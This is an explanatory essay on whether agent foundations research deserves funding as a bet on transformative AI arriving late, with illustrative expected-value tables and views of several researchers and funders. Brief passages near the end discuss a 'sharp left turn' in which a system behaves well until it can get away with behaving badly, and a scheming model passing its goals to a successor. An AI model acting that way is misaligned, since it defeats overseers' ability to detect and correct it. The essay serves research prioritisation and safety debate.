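# Agent theory as a bet on late AI: how timelines should set its share of effort and funding

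## What agent theory is, and what it means to bet on late AI

Agent theory, which people in the field often call agent foundations, is mathematical and conceptual research on idealized agents. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers ask what it would mean for an agent to reason well, predict its own behaviour, and accept correction from people less capable than itself (corrigibility). The subject developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and draws on decision theory, logic and probability. Much of the motivation is a worry that future AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that preventing this may require a better understanding of what a goal-directed system is.

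Agent theory is slow work, and it has mostly produced theorems and sharper concepts, which an AI company cannot apply directly to a product. The case for funding it therefore depends a good deal on how much time remains before transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilization, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. One argument for funding it treats it as a bet that there will be enough time. The theory will probably come too late if transformative AI arrives within a few years, but it could matter a great deal if transformative AI arrives later, or if AI improves slowly enough for researchers to test and revise the theory.

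### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the field's central difficulty with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it through a screen, acts on it through a controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts, so she cannot store a complete model of it. As MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* puts it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head," and a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of Emmy.

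Theorists have a good account of Alexei but no comparable account of Emmy. The account of Alexei is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating what it observes, gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, and it is defined as separate from its environment, as Alexei is from the game.

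The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent's knowledge of itself can prevent it from comparing its options. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about the money. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the five. To evaluate taking the ten, it needs the probability of an outcome B given that action A, which is P(A and B) / P(A). But the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, so P(A) is zero and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

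Reasoning by proof instead of by probability makes matters worse. Suppose an agent searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. If the search runs out, it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P has a proof, a long enough search finds it, and the agent takes the five. P is then true. The five pays 5, and the part about the ten holds because the agent never takes the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five, even though the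 ten pays more. The logic is valid, and more thinking time doesn't help, because a long search is what finds the proof.

A person takes the ten without effort, yet nobody has a satisfactory general account of what "if I had done otherwise" means for an agent that can read its own program. Demski and Garrabrant put this problem under decision theory, and group the rest of the subject into three further clusters:

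- modelling a world larger than oneself, which includes logical uncertainty (being unsure what follows from one's own beliefs);
- building a more capable successor that one can trust, which includes corrigibility;
- keeping an agent's own parts from working against it.

The research continues in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that AIXI fails as an embedded agent in the ways commonly claimed. They focus on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

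Demski and Garrabrant take puzzles like the five-and-ten problem as a sign that the basic concepts are wrong, and they think developers are in a bad position if they build powerful systems with wrong concepts. They say outright that they are not linking particular puzzles to particular failures, so the five-and-ten problem is not a forecast that some future AI will choose five dollars over ten. They also decline to argue, in that paper, that AI safety needs these insights. The paper makes a good case that the confusion exists, but leaves open how much effort and funding should go toward resolving it.

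### How this differs from experiments on trained models

Most safety research is very different from agent theory. Prosaic alignment tries to make AI safe with methods that work on systems built much like today's, which in practice means large neural networks that developers train on data. Researchers change how a model is trained or examine its internals, then measure what happens. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) repeats Kirchner and colleagues' grouping of the alignment literature, which puts agent foundations under "foundational work" and puts interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose output people can't easily check) in a separate cluster with the alignment of large language models.

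Timing matters here because of how quickly each kind of research gets feedback. An experiment on a trained model can fail within weeks, and the researcher then knows to try something else, but it can take years to learn whether a proposed definition of a counterfactual is relevant to any machine that someone will build. Demski and Garrabrant liken the difference to that between science and engineering. MIRI's account similarly describes a computer science theorist whose model no programmer would ever run, because it is meant to explain something that also occurs in programs people do run. If that is right, theory needs time to reach a result and then more time for somebody to turn it into a method. The lead time of a line of research is the number of years between starting it and being able to use its results.

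### Dates, speeds and payoffs

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so it makes sense to plan with a timeline distribution, which is the set of probabilities a person gives to each possible arrival date. A single year leaves out most of what the person believes. For example, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin finds it plausible that AI research will be fully automated in 2028, but also sees a very real chance of a slower course that runs to the mid-2030s. A plan based on his view should account for both possibilities.

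"Early" and "late" mean little without a year attached. Wiblin treats 2036 as an example of long timelines, whereas Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, files 2035 under "medium" and keeps "long" for 2045. (Forethought's dates are for the full automation of AI research and development, which could come some time before AI transforms anything else.)

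The arrival date also gives no information about the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one lasts weeks or months. Forecasters who want to distinguish arrival from speed give a separate date for each milestone. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for instance, has one date for the full automation of coding and another for superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

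Arrival and takeoff are probably linked, though. Researchers at Forethought give two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AI arrives later. First, AI can speed up its own improvement through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and the faster of these feedback loops, especially software, are likely to be automated first. Second, if each further gain in ability is hard and expensive, that delays AI's arrival and also slows takeoff.

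Leverage is how much good a unit of work does if a given scenario comes true, regardless of how likely the scenario is. Work aimed at early arrival is therefore not necessarily worth more just because early arrival is more likely. In a made-up example, a funder puts 60% probability on transformative AI arriving before 2035 and 40% on 2035 or later, and has money for one of two projects. The two middle columns show how much good each project does in each scenario, in arbitrary units.

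| Project | Before 2035 (60%) | 2035 or later (40%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments on current models | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Agent theory | 1 | 20 | 8.6 |

An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs in each scenario, weighted by the probability of that scenario. For theory, this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6, compared with 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 for the alternative. Theory has the higher expected value even though the funder thinks late arrival is less likely.

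Small changes in the estimates reverse this result. The experiments become the better bet if the chance of late arrival falls below 36%, or if it stays at the original 40% but theory's late payoff is below 17.5.

Even if AI arrives late, funding theory can be a mistake if theory takes longer to become useful than AI takes to arrive. If the 40% chance of late AI is split into 25% for 2035 to 2045 and 15% for after 2045, and theory needs twenty years before it is worth 20 and is worth 1 until then, its expected value drops to 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 3.85.

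### Four ways of getting more time

Extra years could come about in several ways, and they are not equally good for theory.

AI progress could stall. Wiblin points out that by 2030 the AI industry is on track to absorb a huge fraction of the world's output of chips and memory, and it then can't keep boosting its growth by taking supply from phones and games. Researchers at Forethought mention a brief "AI winter" as one way advanced AI could arrive around 2035, and note that a winter could crash the value of the leading AI companies. Some of the money for safety research comes from investments in those companies, so a stall might give theorists more years but smaller budgets.

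Transformative AI could need a new kind of system. The abilities that Wiblin lists as possibly missing from current models, and hard to train with current methods, include learning from few examples, coping with situations far from the training data, and original insight. If filling those gaps takes a different design, some of what prosaic alignment has learned about today's networks may not carry over. A theory of agents in general has a better chance of surviving the change, so this is the kind of delay in which theory should look best relative to its competitors. (It also assumes that the new systems resemble the theorists' idealized agents, which nobody can check yet.)

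Governments or companies could pause AI development. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, wants developers to slow down now while researchers pursue a much broader mix of theoretical and empirical alignment work, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with Irving. Unlike the other sources of extra time, a pause happens only if people bring it about. A funder can spend money on securing a pause or on research that would use the extra time, and that research is worth more if a pause happens.

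Finally, AI could arrive early but take off slowly. An AI company might automate its research staff in 2028 and find that progress only doubles in speed, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. Wiblin thinks either this or a ten- or twentyfold speed-up is possible. With the smaller speed-up, theorists could have several years to try ideas on systems that increasingly resemble the agents in their theory, which could be nearly as good for them as late arrival. So a person can expect transformative AI before 2030 and still accept a version of the argument from extra time.

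### Bets, hedges and the four views

People often call agent theory a "hedge" against late AI. Strictly, a hedge is a holding that pays when the rest of the portfolio does badly, as drought insurance pays a farmer when the crop fails. People also use the word loosely for any bet on a less favoured scenario. But everything else may go well in an unlikely scenario, and a project that helps only there adds to the good outcomes without insuring against the bad ones. Theory is clearly a bet on a scenario that many funders think less likely. Showing that it is also a hedge in the strict sense would require evidence that the rest of safety work goes worse when AI arrives late, and a low probability of late arrival is not evidence of that.

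There are four main views on what to do about all this:

- Fund agent theory because AI may well arrive late or take off slowly, and theory would then have time to pay off handsomely.
- Concentrate on early arrival, because it is likely enough, and because a unit of work does more good there, with fewer people on the problem and more danger to avert.
- Fund theory whatever the date, because even unfinished theory can tell future AI researchers what to work on, as Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued.
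- Plan for late arrival, but spend the money on other things that take years to pay off, such as recruiting students or building up AI safety research in China, or on policy, to which MIRI itself has turned.

People who favour early work dispute the table's 40%, or think the 10 is too low. Nesov argues that the 1 is too low, because theory's payoff under early arrival is no longer negligible if AI researchers can pick up a half-built theory in 2029 and finish it. People who prefer other long-term work can accept every number but object that the table has no third row for that work. The disagreements come down to how likely late arrival and slow takeoff are, whether a unit of work counts for more if AI comes early or late, and how long theory takes and whether it could be started later without much loss. Funders must also turn the answers into a budget, since the table compares single projects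 and they have to decide how much of each to fund.

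## The case for funding theory because AI may arrive late

In 2023 David Manheim, a researcher in AI safety and policy, wrote a short defence of agent theory when many people had given up on it. A decade earlier, AI safety had been almost entirely about the mathematics of hypothetical agents. Then machine learning became dominant, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the subject's best-known advocate, said that too little time was left for this research to have much effect. Manheim thought it was too early to conclude that.

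Manheim argues that experimenters often study problems that theorists identified years earlier, which is a reason to value theory whenever AI arrives. People who think AI is close tend to say that researchers have years, not decades, to solve safety. Manheim replies that this assumes policy will fail, since regulation or a slowdown could push the deadline back. He adds that early arrival would hurt the prospects of every approach, not only theory. If technical progress turns out slower, a fundamental advance has a better chance of leading somebody to a safer way of building AI.

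Manheim also separates two deadlines that people often conflate, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at roughly human level across most tasks, and the arrival of superintelligence. Stopgaps such as limits on deployment, human oversight and prosaic alignment might keep AGI in check for a decade, or optimistically two, but he doesn't expect them to work on superintelligence. On this view, AGI could arrive in 2030 and theorists might still have until the 2040s. In an April 2025 comment on Vladimir_Nesov's post, he repeated that superintelligence could be a long way off even if an early form of AGI comes soon, and complained that people treat their most likely scenario as if it were certain. People who are sure that AGI is close can therefore still accept the argument, as long as they believe that nobody will use AGI to build superintelligence quickly while the stopgaps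 are in place.

Even if there is enough time for theory, funding it isn't justified if the same people and money would do more good elsewhere. Manheim accepts that theory would be a poor use of money if research on language models were badly short of funds, and a poor use of people if theorists were just as well suited to machine learning. In 2023 he thought neither was true.

The point about people makes a large difference to the sums. In the made-up table above, experiments beat theory once the chance of late arrival falls below 36%. Now take a mathematician who would be half as productive at experiments as a trained machine learning researcher, so that her experiments are worth 5 if AI arrives early and 2 if it arrives late. If p is the chance of late arrival, her theory is worth 1 + 19p and her experiments 5 − 3p. Theory is the better use of her time whenever p is above about 18%. But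 a funder isn't stuck with the mathematician and could hire the machine learning researcher instead, so this is a better argument for letting existing theorists carry on than for training many more of them. (Theory is also cheap, because it needs few programmers and little computing power.)

Finally, Manheim argues that agent theory adds less to AI capabilities than almost any other safety research, so funding it is unlikely to do harm. One reader who largely agreed with him was less sure about this, and had kept several ideas to himself for over a year because a theory of how planning works might help someone build a better planner. The risk does seem low, because no AI company can do much with a theorem about idealized agents. But that is also why theory is slow to become useful, and if developers could apply a version of it directly, its risk would need to be reassessed.

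Manheim doesn't ask for much based on these arguments. He expects no direct safety benefit from theory within a few years, and says it would be foolish to give too little support to work that is critical to the coming decade.

### Ord's wide range of dates

Manheim says that long timelines are possible but doesn't say how likely they are. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, puts his median for transformative AI at 2038 in *Broad Timelines* (2026). His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival before about 2029 and a 10% chance of arrival after about 2126. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this high threshold because he wants to know the date by which safety work has to have produced results. In a July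 2026 interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), his median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

Ord gives such a wide range mainly because well-informed people keep disagreeing. Anyone with a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that the people who disagree with them are seeing things more clearly. Many of these well-informed people also have wide ranges, including some with a reputation for expecting AI very soon.

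Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against early arrival, giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks people who already work on AI safety are doing this, and may have gone past hedging to betting on early arrival. For example, he estimates a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. A community that shared this estimate and put 40% of its effort into preparing for that case would be hedging. If it put in 90%, it would be betting, and would have very little prepared for an arrival in 2038.

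Ord says he isn't sure which of these is closer to the truth, because nobody can see the whole portfolio. His evidence is that he hears far more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but pleas are a weak guide to where people and money go. One commenter on the essay thought the community was hedging badly against early arrival, since researchers working on problems other than alignment hardly ever ask how anyone would solve them in time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that ranges should be wide but still thought most people should focus on early arrival. Ord has given a good reason to check the balance, though it may be fine as it is.

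### From a book to a research programme

A book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the publishing deal, the writing, the wait for publication and another year or more for people to read and act on it. Ord once thought this left him no time to write another. But if there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, the book has a 4 in 5 chance of being in time, so it keeps 80% of the value he would have given it if he had ignored AI timelines.

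A funder can do the same calculation for any project that is worth nothing if it comes too late. The share of its value that remains is the probability that AI takes longer to arrive than the project takes to finish. Ord's figures for his own distribution give that share for four lead times, counting from 2026.

| Lead time | Chance that AI arrives first | Share of value left |
| --- | --- | --- |
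| 3 years | 10% | 90% |
| 5 years | 20% | 80% |
| 12 years | 50% | 50% |
| 100 years | 90% | 10% |

On these numbers a twelve-year theory programme loses half its value, which is serious, but projects often differ in value by much more than a factor of two. In the interview Ord says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value to early AI, and that this hardly matters if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He adds, however, that direct work on AI safety is more valuable now because fewer people are doing it than will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing late.

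This much applies to theory as well as books, and Ord includes foundational research among the slow projects he thinks people underrate. In the interview he adds alternatives to current alignment methods to that list.

Theory differs from a book in other ways. Ord can list the stages of a book and say roughly how long each one takes. Nobody can do that for a theory of embedded agents, so a funder doesn't know which row of the table applies. An experienced author with a contract will also almost certainly produce a book, whereas a theory programme can run for decades without reaching a usable result. Suppose theory takes twelve years and has a 1 in 10 chance of working. It then keeps 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, of the value it would have if it were certain to succeed and AI were certain not to arrive first. To match the book at 80%, a successful theory would have to be worth 16 times as much as a successful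 book. That is quite possible if the theory makes superintelligence safe, but the argument now depends on how valuable a successful theory would be and how likely it is to succeed, and Ord's distribution doesn't provide an estimate of either.

A book also needs only to be read to have an effect. Ord says many people who now work on the largest risks tell him they were inspired by *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future. A theorem, by contrast, improves safety only after somebody turns it into a method and an AI company chooses to use it.

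A funder can pay for theory a few years at a time and stop if AI starts to look very close. Unlike a half-finished book, the results so far might still be of some use to whoever is working on safety by then.

### If the next AI is built differently

Unlike a book about AI risk, technical research usually needs a correct guess about how future AI will work to be useful. Ord himself argued in 2014 that early work loses value because researchers can't yet see what the problem will look like, which he called nearsightedness. Agent theorists reply that they are studying something that will still be there when the technology changes.

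Ord points out that nine years before his essay there were no large language models and no transformers, the network design those models use. If transformative AI arrives in 2035 or later, it could be as unfamiliar to today's researchers as current models would have been to researchers in early 2017. He therefore advises people who take late arrival seriously to be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world. Interpretability research on one kind of network is a clear example.

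In the essay *Agent foundations*, a theorist describes agency as "substrate-independent", meaning it doesn't depend on what the agent is made of. The five-and-ten problem, for example, can trap any agent that proves things about its own program, whether that program is a neural network or something nobody has invented yet. A good solution ought to apply to both.

If AI arrives late, it is also more likely to need a new design. In the interview, Ord says that if larger versions of today's systems haven't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, further conceptual breakthroughs may be necessary. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that transformative AI needs a new design. If it does, it has an 80% chance of arriving after 2035, and if it doesn't, a 30% chance. The probability of a new design given late arrival is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.21), or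 about 53%. Under these assumptions, a funder who supports theory in case AI arrives late is planning for a world where today's methods have more likely than not fallen short.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research training programme MATS, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that brings people from other sciences into AI safety, and explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). He saw it as a home for basic research that is unlikely to succeed but might be critical in some bad scenarios, or if AGI arrives later than he expects. In the discussion of the piece, he named two situations where he thought agent theory would be most useful. One was an "AGI winter", a lull in progress toward AGI long enough for researchers to work out how to design a highly reliable agent. In the other, governments ban superintelligence for a while, less powerful AI systems work on making it safe, and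 people who know the existing theory check the systems' results.

An AI winter would be much better for theory if it came from the limits of current methods than if it came from a shortage of money or chips. After a shortage, developers would probably return to the same kind of network, and the people doing experiments on those networks would have had the extra years too.

A commenter called James replied that slow projects should wait until people know they have the time. That would be sensible if people could recognise an AI winter early. But Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, and a twelve-year programme that starts only once everyone agrees there is a winter could easily outlast it.

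AIXI provides some evidence that theory can survive a change in technology, at least in the sense that researchers still find it worth using. Hutter devised it years before deep learning came to dominate AI research. In July 2026, Wyeth and colleagues announced AIXI Labs, an organisation that tries to prove safety results about variants of AIXI and extend them to agents based on language models.

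Whether AIXI describes the new systems is harder to say. AIXI Labs expects agents trained by reinforcement continuously over long periods to become more like AIXI as they become more powerful, but isn't sure how closely they will resemble it. One critic argues that AIXI solves the wrong problem, because it maximises a reward regardless of what the reward was for. Developers use reward as a signal of what they want, and they have settled on training methods that keep the signal working, such as short episodes in which people can judge the result. If the critic is right, AIXI has survived only because it never described the systems that people build, and a theory can be general enough to cover every future design and still miss what matters about all of them. *Agent foundations* acknowledges a related weakness, which is that theorists are still working out which mathematical objects are the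 right ones.

### Testing theory during a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff could help theory even if transformative AI arrives before 2030, because it would give theorists the feedback they have mostly lacked.

In the same discussion, Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until 2024, said she had been unhappy with the research from its first two years. She had seen many theoretical ideas that seemed compelling but never led to anything practical, because nothing forced researchers to turn abstract notions into claims about real systems. She still wanted PIBBSS to start from theory, but with ways of testing it.

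Slow takeoff would give theorists a series of systems on which to test their theories. Suppose a theorist works out the conditions under which an agent stops accepting correction. Experimenters train a model that meets those conditions and check whether it resists correction. If it doesn't, the theorist looks for the faulty assumption and revises it. A year later, they try again with a more capable model that is closer to the idealized agent. A good theory should predict better as systems come to resemble the agents it describes, and checking this requires several generations of systems. A takeoff that lasts a few weeks wouldn't leave time for even one revision.

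The critic of AIXI Labs suggested a test along these lines: a sequence of agents, each better than the last at working out what people want from the signals they give, ending with one that ignores those signals, as AIXI would. The early agents would have to resemble those developers actually train. If somebody built such a sequence, his objection would be much weaker, and if serious attempts kept failing, that would count against AIXI as a model of future AI.

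Lucas Teixeira, who helped set research strategy at PIBBSS after Ammann, favoured immediate feedback from today's deep learning systems over the older path from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. Adam Scholl, another commenter, questioned this, asking whether Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their work that way. Teixeira answered that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had gained nothing from the industrial technology of their day. Carnot seems to support Teixeira's view more than Scholl's, because although his theory of heat engines was far more abstract than anything an engineer needed, he had plenty of steam engines to think about when he wrote it. The first agent theorists had no capable artificial agents to study, but a slow takeoff would provide some for later theorists.

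James, the commenter who wanted slow projects to wait, had a more serious objection. He argued that aligning AI is much easier if takeoff is slow, because developers can find problems in weaker systems and fix them before the next ones arrive. All the prominent approaches already rely on this. So even if theorists do good work, AI companies will probably go ahead with the easier methods. Those methods will probably be enough if takeoff is slow, but if it is fast, everyone dies. He saw two ways theory or related research could still change the outcome. Someone could produce evidence of a coming fast takeoff strong enough to make companies pause or drop their plans, or theorists could find a method so good that companies would prefer it even in a slow takeoff. He thought both unlikely, though he added that this didn't make the work bad.

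Some made-up numbers illustrate how much this weakens the argument. Suppose the usual methods leave a 40% risk of catastrophe in a fast takeoff and a 5% risk in a slow one, and that a finished theory would remove a tenth of the remaining risk. The theory would then reduce the risk by 4 percentage points in the fast takeoff and by half a point in the slow one. To be worth as much in the slow takeoff, it would have to be eight times as likely to be ready in time. It might well be, since a fast takeoff leaves hardly any time to finish it. But half a point is a much smaller benefit than theorists usually have in mind.

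Kidd replied that takeoff speed mattered less to him than how long AGI takes to arrive and whether there will be a "sharp left turn". In such a turn, an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new situations but its good behaviour does not. That possibility suggests the best answer to James, which is that the 5% may be far too low. Trial and error works when developers can see a failure and survive it. More years of testing don't help much with a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly. Ord thinks gradual progress is somewhat safer because people can stay involved and correct mistakes, but he also warns that a scheming model could help design its successor and pass on its goals. Manheim's distinction between the two deadlines also applies here, because methods that developers perfected on AGI could fail on superintelligence.

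If such hidden failures make up much of the danger, a slow takeoff gives theorists plenty of useful work and time to improve it. But James is right that theory adds little if most failures appear early and do little damage. Slow takeoff is therefore a weaker reason to fund theory than a late arrival brought about by a new kind of AI, which would also set back the experimenters.

### What theorists themselves are planning for

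If the possibility of late AI were a main motive for working on agent theory, we would expect theorists to say so, and some have. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an older essay, says that people should work on what would save humanity if AGI comes in 20 or 50 years, as well as on what would help within 10. Its author thanks Demski, among others, for related conversations.

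More recently, however, Wyeth has written on his profile page that as of mid-2025 he put the chance of AGI in the next few years below 50%. He still thought it high enough that he should get safety research out as fast as possible and worry less about long-term goals such as academic success. By the time AIXI Labs launched, he had become more convinced that timelines may be short, partly because he had made poor predictions based on his ideas about the limits of language models. He was also moving from curiosity-driven agent theory toward more direct safety research.

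AIXI Labs plans partly for late AI. It says its timelines are very uncertain and it wants to reduce risk across a broad range of scenarios. One of its aims is to turn provably cautious variants of AIXI into methods that AI companies will adopt, which it thinks could plausibly succeed only if timelines are slightly longer and alignment turns out to be easy. It also hopes to clear up basic confusions about intelligence and corrigibility, if there is time. But a top priority is making the case that superintelligence is dangerous, so that scientists agree sooner and a pause becomes more likely.

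Wyeth's change of direction also weakens Manheim's claim that theorists have little else to offer. Some theorists can evidently move partway toward applied work while still using the mathematics they are good at, so their alternative to pure theory is better than Manheim supposed.

Ord would have people specialise in different arrival dates, while governments and the safety community make sure that somebody is working on each plausible period. If even theorists who think AI will probably take longer than a few years are turning to early scenarios, work on late ones won't get done unless someone deliberately funds it.

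## The case for concentrating on early arrival

Greenblatt argues that most people in AI safety, or at least most of the field's talent, should focus on early arrival, mainly because work focused there has more leverage. This advice could therefore be right even if early arrival isn't the most likely outcome.

Early scenarios are more neglected. If AI companies fully automate their own research in 2028, the people trying to make this safe will mostly be those already in the field. If it takes until 2040, many more people will have joined, and one person's work today will be a smaller part of the total. Early scenarios are also easier to target, because less will have changed by then. An experimenter who wants to reduce the danger in 2028 can reasonably study this year's models.

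Greenblatt also expects early arrival to be riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work do more good where the danger is greater. He says this depends on his views about how large the risk is and which kinds of work are best. For instance, effort makes little difference if disaster is almost certain. Finally, he expects plans for the next few years to suffer less from bias, because people think more concretely about the near future than about the distant future.

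A scenario with high leverage still has to be reasonably likely. Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research and development at maybe 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Counting from March 2026, when Ord's essay came out, those periods end in September 2028 and March 2031. Ord gives transformative AI only a 20% chance within five years, but their views differ less than these numbers do, because Greenblatt is forecasting an earlier milestone. Greenblatt says that deferring to other experts would widen his distribution a bit and move his median later, but he doesn't think this makes much difference to his advice.

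But his estimates have moved a lot. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that full automation in under three years looked roughly half as likely as before. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. New models had beaten his expectations, and AI agents had completed software projects that would take people months, though they still showed poor judgement in research. He warned that these guesses were unstable and said that just thinking a bit more over the previous week had moved him toward longer timelines.

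### Whether early work still helps if AI arrives late

Greenblatt expects that if AI comes late, work aimed at early arrival will still be useful in most areas and will generally do little harm. He thinks work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. The made-up table in the first section follows this pattern, with experiments worth 10 early and 4 late, and theory worth 1 early and 20 late. But if Greenblatt is right, the 4 may be too low. With a 40% chance of late arrival, experiments have a higher expected value than theory if they are worth more than 6.5 late.

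A payoff that high is plausible if the transformative AI of 2040 is a larger version of today's models, but much less plausible if it requires a new design.

Work aimed at early arrival can also do harm if AI comes late. Ord warns that if many years pass without the transformation that safety advocates talked about, people may treat their ideas as discredited, and the advocates could have little influence left when it matters. He therefore advises people who take late arrival seriously to be more reluctant to say things that would look foolish if it happened. One reader of Greenblatt's comment worried instead that AI companies such as Anthropic reason that powerful AI could be close, so they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and then push the forefront forward. These are better objections to some kinds of advocacy, and to building more powerful AI in the name of safety, than to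 prosaic alignment, because experiments that measure how a model behaves have little to do with either harm.

Greenblatt thinks the strongest counterargument concerns "better futures" work, which aims to make the future as good as possible instead of only preventing catastrophe. If a large share of effort should go to this work, and if it has more leverage when AI arrives late, then more people should plan for late arrival. He currently disagrees with both premises but is very uncertain. Even if he changed his mind, agent theory wouldn't gain much, because its main purpose is to prevent AI systems from pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. The extra effort would more naturally go to people working on ethics or political institutions.

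### Levin's calculation

Greenblatt doesn't estimate in his comment how much more a unit of work counts if AI arrives early, but Trevor Levin does in *Timelines to what?* (2026), a post on Multiplier, the newsletter of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Levin wants people to plan around the dates when humanity will make its most important decisions about AI, rather than the date when AI reaches some level of ability. Humanity has probably made some of those decisions already. Others will come shortly before or after somebody builds an AI that could cause human extinction, and if people survive that, they will still have to decide how to use AI to improve civilisation.

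For the timing of these decisions, Levin uses rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. They are noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecasts of AI capabilities. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031, but 60% of the importance he assigns to these decisions falls after 2032. Levin then multiplies each period's share by an estimate of leverage, with 2029 to 2036 as the baseline.

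| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Rescaled share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The years before 2029 go from the smallest share of decision importance to the largest share of the weight, and the years after 2036 do the reverse.

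Levin's example is a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028, makes its holder 40% more effective in each later year, and stops mattering after 2036. In a simplified calculation without the leverage multipliers, someone who goes straight to work contributes in all three periods up to 2036 and scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The student misses the first period and scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the multipliers, going straight to work scores 90 and the degree still scores 63. Levin says it is better to start immediately, even if one is less effective.

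The conclusion depends on the multipliers, and Levin has little basis for them. He took them from Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey, using the median answers to what he calls a slightly different question. He doesn't say what the question was or how many people answered it. He admits that he adapted the answers crudely and that the numbers may be totally wrong, but he thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones.

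The ranking holds with smaller multipliers than Levin's. Suppose the multiplier is m before 2029 and 1/m after 2036. The early period then outweighs the late one if 15m is greater than 40/m, or m is above about 1.6. With m = 2, the four shares are 32%, 26%, 21% and 21%, so early work still comes first, but by a much smaller margin. But someone who thinks leverage is equal in all periods would put 40% of the weight after 2036. Researchers at Forethought also argue that the usual case for higher leverage in early scenarios omits considerations that favor later ones.

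The result is also sensitive to the 15%. Greenblatt's probability of early automation roughly halved in 2025 and almost doubled in 2026, and his view of when the important decisions will come could presumably move as much. With the other periods rescaled in proportion, the years before 2029 would get 26% of the final weight if the 15% were 7.5%, and 65% if it were 30%. Anyone who uses the calculation to set a budget should expect to revise it often, which is awkward for research that takes a decade.

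Levin doesn't tell everyone to give up on slow projects, and he isn't sure that the safety field's current balance between early and late scenarios is far from the one his figures imply. So a funder could accept his multipliers and still see no reason to cut support for work on late arrival.

### What the calculation means for theory

Levin's figures can be applied to agent theory, though he doesn't discuss it. Suppose a theory programme that starts now produces nothing usable until the end of 2036. On the unweighted figures, it is in time for 40% of what matters, so it has to be 2.5 times as useful in the remaining time to do as much good as work that helps in every period. On the weighted figures, it is in time for only 13% and has to be almost eight times as useful. Ord's slow projects with 10 or 100 times the impact would meet either requirement, but this doesn't settle whether theory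 is one of them.

The unweighted 40% is surprisingly favorable to theorists, given that it comes from someone who expects AI research to be automated fairly soon. As in Manheim's argument about superintelligence, a theory could arrive after AI companies automate their research and still be in time for many of the most important decisions.

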